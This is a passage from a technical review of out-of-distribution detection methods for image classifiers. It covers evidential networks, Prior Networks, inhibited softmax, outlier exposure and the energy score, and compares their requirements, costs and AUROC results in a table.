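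Ray's method combines distances in feature space with the entropy of the class probabilities. A small additional network learns how to weigh the two by training on noise and on 5,000 images of house numbers, so the method's scores on those two sets do not measure how well it detects unseen kinds of input. A version trained with noise alone still reached 92.2% on house numbers and 89.1% on the CIFAR-100 classes, so most of the lead does not depend on training with house numbers. Some of the lead may come from the classifier, which was 93.1% accurate.

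Ray's comparison has no results for Prior Networks or inhibited softmax either. The 2026 evidence against evidential networks does not necessarily apply to them, because Prior Networks train on outliers and inhibited softmax changes the penultimate layer. A fair test would compare both methods with outlier exposure and the energy score on a current network, with the same outliers for every method that uses them.

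### Requirements, cost and evidence

Every method in the table needs one pass per prediction, and all except distillation train a single network. The percentages are AUROC values from different networks, so they can't be used to rank the rows.

| Method | Outlier data | Change to the network | Extra cost | Most informative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibited softmax | No | Added constant, bell-shaped layer, no output biases | Very small | 93.1% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 86.6% for a plain network (Możejko and colleagues) |
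| Reverse KL Prior Network | Yes | None, but sensitive to batch normalization | Training on outliers | 98.2% on the same pair in 2019, 72.6% in the test by Shen and colleagues |
| Nandy and colleagues' loss | Yes | None | Training on outliers | 94.5% on CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, 91.2% for outlier exposure with the same outliers |
| Evidential network | No | Non-negative evidence as output | Very small | 74.3% on far ImageNet tests, 77.9% for a plain network (Hofman and colleagues) |
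| Posterior Network | No | Few features, one density model per class | Density models | 56.4% on the same ImageNet tests |
| Belief Matching | No | None | Very small | 97.5% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 71.5% with CIFAR-100 as the task (Shen and colleagues) |
| Bootstrap distillation | No | Dirichlet output | 100 networks to train first | 97.2% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers (Shen and colleagues) |
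| Outlier exposure | Yes | None | Training on outliers | 98.3% on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, 89.5% for a plain network (Nandy and colleagues) |
| Energy score | Optional | None | None on a finished network | 88.0% average, 86.7% for maximum probability on the same network (Ray) |
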